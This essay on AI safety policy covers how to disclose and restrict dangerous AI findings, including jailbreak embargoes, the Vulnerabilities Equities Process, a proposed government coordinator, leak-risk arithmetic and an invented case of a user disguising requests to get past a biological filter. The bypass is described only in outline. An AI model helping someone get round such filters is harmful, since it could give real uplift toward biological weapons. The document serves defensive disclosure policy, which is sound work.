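5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

OpenAI would choose the early recipients by how much they can protect others, how long they need to act, and whether they can handle sensitive information. It would apply the same criteria to comparable organizations, and the maintainers would make the final decision. Zorz mentions no way for an excluded organization to appeal. OpenAI left the length of the embargo open and asked for advice. Participants would reconsider the date if attackers began using the flaw, if information leaked, if a public patch revealed the flaw, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk. OpenAI also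 warned that even limited details can reveal a flaw.

An embargo suits a jailbreak better than a dangerous capability because developers can repair their filters, after which the jailbreak loses much of its value. If a model's published weights contain dangerous knowledge of biology, however, the problem would remain when the embargo ended. Embargoes on jailbreaks can also be hard to coordinate. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company can repair only its own, and they may disagree about when to publish.

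### When agencies argue over a secret

Governments find software flaws too, and sometimes want to keep them secret, because spies can use an unrepaired flaw to break into foreign computers. American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret ("equities" are the interests each agency has at stake). A charter published in 2017 sets the rules.

An agency that learns of a software flaw unknown to its maker submits the flaw and recommends either telling the maker or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to respond, and any that disagree have another seven to seek agreement. If they cannot agree, a board of officials from the main security and economic departments decides, by majority vote if necessary. An outvoted agency can appeal to the National Security Council, but the maker cannot because it does not know about the flaw.

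The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether a patch would work. It weighs these points against the flaw's value to spies and police, and considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. The charter favors disclosure unless the government has an overriding reason for secrecy, and every year the board must reconsider each flaw that was kept secret.

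A tool for exploiting a security flaw can be kept secret for years and still cause great damage if it is stolen. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before its tool for exploiting it was stolen. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many users had not installed it by May, when attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry virus to hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals.

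Arguing each case also takes time. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled in 2026. If the government's own discoveries grow as quickly, the board will struggle to keep up. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change because AI is finding more flaws. Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

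A similar board for CBRN findings would let the health department object when a security agency wanted to keep a biological danger secret. The choice would be somewhat different because the United States has renounced biological and chemical weapons, so it could not legitimately use such findings in an attack. But an intelligence agency might still want to leave a flaw in a foreign chatbot unfixed so it could watch the people exploiting it.

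### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and adapted coordinated disclosure to AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Under their plan, developers, independent researchers or anyone else who found a dangerous capability could report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass serious reports to a working group of agencies and companies able to respond. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively chose the health department to lead on biology, the Department of Homeland Security on chemistry, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological weapons. The most severe threats would go to the president and the National Security Council.

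The plan is meant to give defenders time. They have that time as long as attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

In one of the plan's invented scenarios, academic testers discover that a biological design tool can propose dangerous viruses that DNA companies' screening would miss. A military laboratory checks the finding, and officials ask the tool's developer to restrict access. Agencies and DNA companies then improve the screening, while other specialists explore whether the tool could help design vaccines. Many more developers could build a similar tool within six to twelve months, so the early report gives defenders about that long to prepare.

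Several parts of the plan are unfinished. O'Brien and colleagues want a scale that matches each level of danger to an action, such as "track" or "act", but leave other experts to write it. They warn that one person might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths while another takes it to mean a thousand. They call for reporting deadlines without setting any. They also note that nobody has clear authority to settle disputes between evaluators and developers about how serious a finding is, but they don't propose who should have it.

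The coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is modest for a federal program, but close to CAISI's entire budget.

Congress has not created the coordinator. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, an order from President Biden required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The closest thing to a coordinator now is the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June 2026. The White House launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

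Gold Eagle coordinates repairs to software but does not order companies to make them. At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, cites experts who considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. A report about a model's knowledge of pathogens would still have to go elsewhere.

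O'Brien and colleagues also suggested limited protection from antitrust law for companies that share safety information. A proposed amendment from June 2026, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would go further, protecting companies that exchange information about AI security risks in good faith, and companies that coordinate a delay in training or releasing models, if they first notify the attorney general in writing. This would remove much of the legal doubt about agreements to delay a dangerous model, though companies could use such an agreement to hold back a competitor.

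### Who can object

| Procedure | Who decides | Criteria | Deadline | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light Protocol | The sender | Mainly risks to the organizations involved | None | Nobody, though recipients can ask the sender for permission |
| Coordinated disclosure, in OpenAI's version | The software's maintainers | Protective role, time needed and ability to handle sensitive information | Not yet set | No appeal described |
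| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | A board of agencies | Public security, intelligence value, business and foreign relations | Working days for the early steps, then yearly review | Agencies on the board |
| O'Brien and colleagues' plan | The coordinator, then a lead agency | A scale of severity that others would write | Recommended but not set | No appeal described |

The lack of appeals is a serious weakness. Evaluators, employees and excluded developers sometimes know enough to object to a secret, although people who do not know it exists cannot. In ordinary classification, if an agency refuses to declassify a document, the person who asked can eventually appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, which has often overruled the original decision. A similar panel could hear disputes about CBRN findings without making the findings public.

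### How many readers are too many

None of the four procedures includes a way to work out how many people to tell. One illustrative rule, which is not from any of them, is to share with a group if the harm its members can prevent is greater than the chance of a leak times the harm the leak would cause.

Thurnherr points out that leaks become more likely as more people receive the information. If each reader independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among *n* readers is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

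| Readers | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |

Suppose a leak would kill 100 people. Telling 20 specialists would prevent 60 deaths, with 9.5 expected deaths from a leak, so the rule supports telling them. Telling 500 people would prevent 95 deaths, with 92 expected deaths from a leak. The rule narrowly allows this too, but it would be a bad choice, because telling the small group saves about 50 lives on balance and telling the large one saves only about three. The decider should therefore compare several possible groups and choose the one with the greatest net benefit.

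O'Brien and colleagues consider it an advantage that the coordinator could send a report to a whole working group at once, perhaps through a mailing list. Their tentative list for biology includes 16 offices and advisory bodies besides the lead department. By the same calculation, three readers at each of these 16 would make the chance of a leak about 21 percent. That risk may be acceptable for a notice that a capability exists, but not for a transcript of the model's most dangerous answers.

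In practice, readers' chances of leaking a document are not independent. If all 20 specialists kept the document on one server, and it could leak only through a break-in there, the total chance of a leak would depend on the server, not the number of readers. Adding one careless organization could raise the risk more than adding ten careful people. The 0.5 percent figure is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one.

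Estimates of harm are even less certain. If a leak might kill anywhere from ten people to a hundred thousand, the rule can justify almost any decision. When several companies hold the same finding and each decides alone, the company with the lowest estimate of the danger may publish it, even if all the others would keep it secret. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Companies can reduce the problem by comparing their estimates before any of them publishes.

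Whoever decides what to share may also have a stake in the decision. A developer can exaggerate the danger of admitting that its filter failed, and an intelligence agency can exaggerate the value of a flaw it wants to use. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 raised similar concerns. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes that decision to a "war of influence" among people close to the president and describes CAISI as only peripherally involved, though the center appears to have tested the model days earlier. A calculation cannot correct for such bias if people with a stake in the result supply the numbers. An independent specialist should estimate the harms before those people make their case.

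### An invented incident

Suppose a reviewer at an American AI company finds that a user got past the company's biological filter by disguising a series of requests. The model gave some help with a pathogen before the classifier ended the conversation. The company has the user's email address and payment details but does not know who the user is, what the user wanted, or whether the model's answers were correct.

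The company can split the information about the incident into five parts and decide who receives each one. If it sent everything to everyone, the police would receive biological details they could not interpret, and competitors would receive the name of a person who might be innocent. The dates below are examples and would vary with the danger.

| Piece | Who receives it | Date for review |
|---|---|---|
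| How the user got past the filter | The company's engineers at once; CAISI and other affected developers within two days | 30 days |
| The user's identity | Police at once, if there are signs of a planned attack | 90 days |
| What the model was able to do | Government experts within a day, then UK AISI; other developers in outline | Six months, or before the next model's release |
| The model's dangerous answers | About five government specialists | Every year |
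| The fact that the filter failed | Officials with the first notice; the public after the repair | 30 days |

Other developers need **the bypass** because it may also work on their models. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers it, but the company would have to contact affected developers outside the Forum separately. The message should carry the strict version of the amber label, so that recipients can show it to their engineers but not their clients. If the user's wording contains dangerous details, the company can replace them with a harmless subject that the filter also blocks, and check that the bypass still works. After 30 days the company could publish a general description, unless an important model remains vulnerable. It should keep the exact wording private for longer if that wording works on models with public weights.

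**The user's identity** is the hardest information to decide whether to share, because a wrong decision could harm an innocent person or let an attack go ahead. Students and unpaid security researchers also get past filters, so doing so doesn't prove that someone is planning an attack. Two trained reviewers should read the whole conversation the same day. If the user named a target or described obtaining materials, the company should call the FBI immediately. Federal law lets communications companies voluntarily give officials a user's records when they believe in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury, but how the law applies to chatbots is unsettled.

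Without such signs, the company could suspend the account and describe the user's behavior to government experts without naming the user. The Forum's agreement covers people who attack safeguards, so it might also allow the company to identify the user to other members. The company should wait until investigators find better evidence before doing so, because a mistaken warning could get someone banned from six services with no clear way to appeal. If the police are no longer interested after 90 days, the company should delete its separate file on the user.

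Government experts need **the capability finding** to judge whether the model provided real uplift. Under Ortega's proposal, the company would have to notify an agency within 24 hours, because the incident weakens the claim that its safeguards work. This first notice could state the general field and how advanced the help seemed to be. UK AISI should receive the same notice, since its testers may see something the Americans missed. Other developers need to know only which kind of task to test on their own models, and the public can read the overall conclusion in the next system card. If the experts find that the model's answers were wrong, the company can publish that conclusion sooner.

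**The hazardous content** should go only to the few specialists who must check it. With five readers, the illustrative chance of a leak is 2.5 percent, and they can lower it by reading the transcript on one secure computer instead of receiving copies. Other developers can repair their filters without the transcript, and an ally's experts can usually work from the summary. Police may need it as evidence, but the company can preserve a sealed copy for a court. The transcript should not become public merely because a year has passed, and the yearly review should establish whether anyone still needs it and whether the company can destroy its remaining copies.

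**The fact that a safeguard failed** helps attackers least, especially after the repair. The company could announce that someone got past a biological safeguard and received some help from the model, and that the company has fixed the flaw and informed the authorities. It should not name the pathogen or hint at the method. An announcement before the repair could encourage others to look for the same weakness, but the company also has an obvious motive to delay indefinitely. It should therefore publish within 30 days unless the police or an independent reviewer gives a written reason for more time, for example that the news would endanger an arrest.

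The pieces of information are not always easy to separate. A capability summary that names a precise laboratory step may be nearly as dangerous as the transcript, and a public statement on the day of an arrest could identify the user. Someone should read all the outgoing messages together before the company sends them and check what a recipient could learn by combining them.

### When secrecy should end

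Restrictions on sharing information can have a sunset date, when the information becomes public unless someone renews the restriction, or a review date, when someone must decide again but the information stays secret unless they release it. A sunset date suits the fact that a filter failed, because the most likely mistake is that a company will hide the failure for too long. For the model's dangerous answers, a review date is more suitable because publishing them by mistake could be irreversible.

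Ordinary American classification uses both approaches. An official who classifies a document must set a date or event that ends the secrecy, normally within ten years and at most 25. Most historically valuable records become public automatically after 25 years, but agencies can get exemptions, and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret beyond 50 years.

AI findings need much earlier reviews because a jailbreak may stop working within days, and a capability that only one model has today may be common within a year. A secret is also more likely to leak the longer it is held. If the 0.5 percent chance of a leak applies to each reader every year, a group of 20 has about a 63 percent chance of leaking a secret within ten years. Officials who restrict a dangerous finding should therefore use the time to prepare for its release, for example by improving DNA screening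 or developing treatments.

An embargo needs more than a fixed date because circumstances can change suddenly. OpenAI's reasons for revisiting an embargo, such as a leak or an attack, would also work for CBRN findings. The release of a comparable model with public weights should be another reason. In each case, continued secrecy may hurt defenders more than attackers.

The person who first restricted the information should not be the only one to review the restriction, since lifting it can look like admitting that it was never necessary. Companies and agencies could also publish how many restrictions they renew each year, which would let outsiders see how often temporary secrecy becomes permanent without revealing what is secret.
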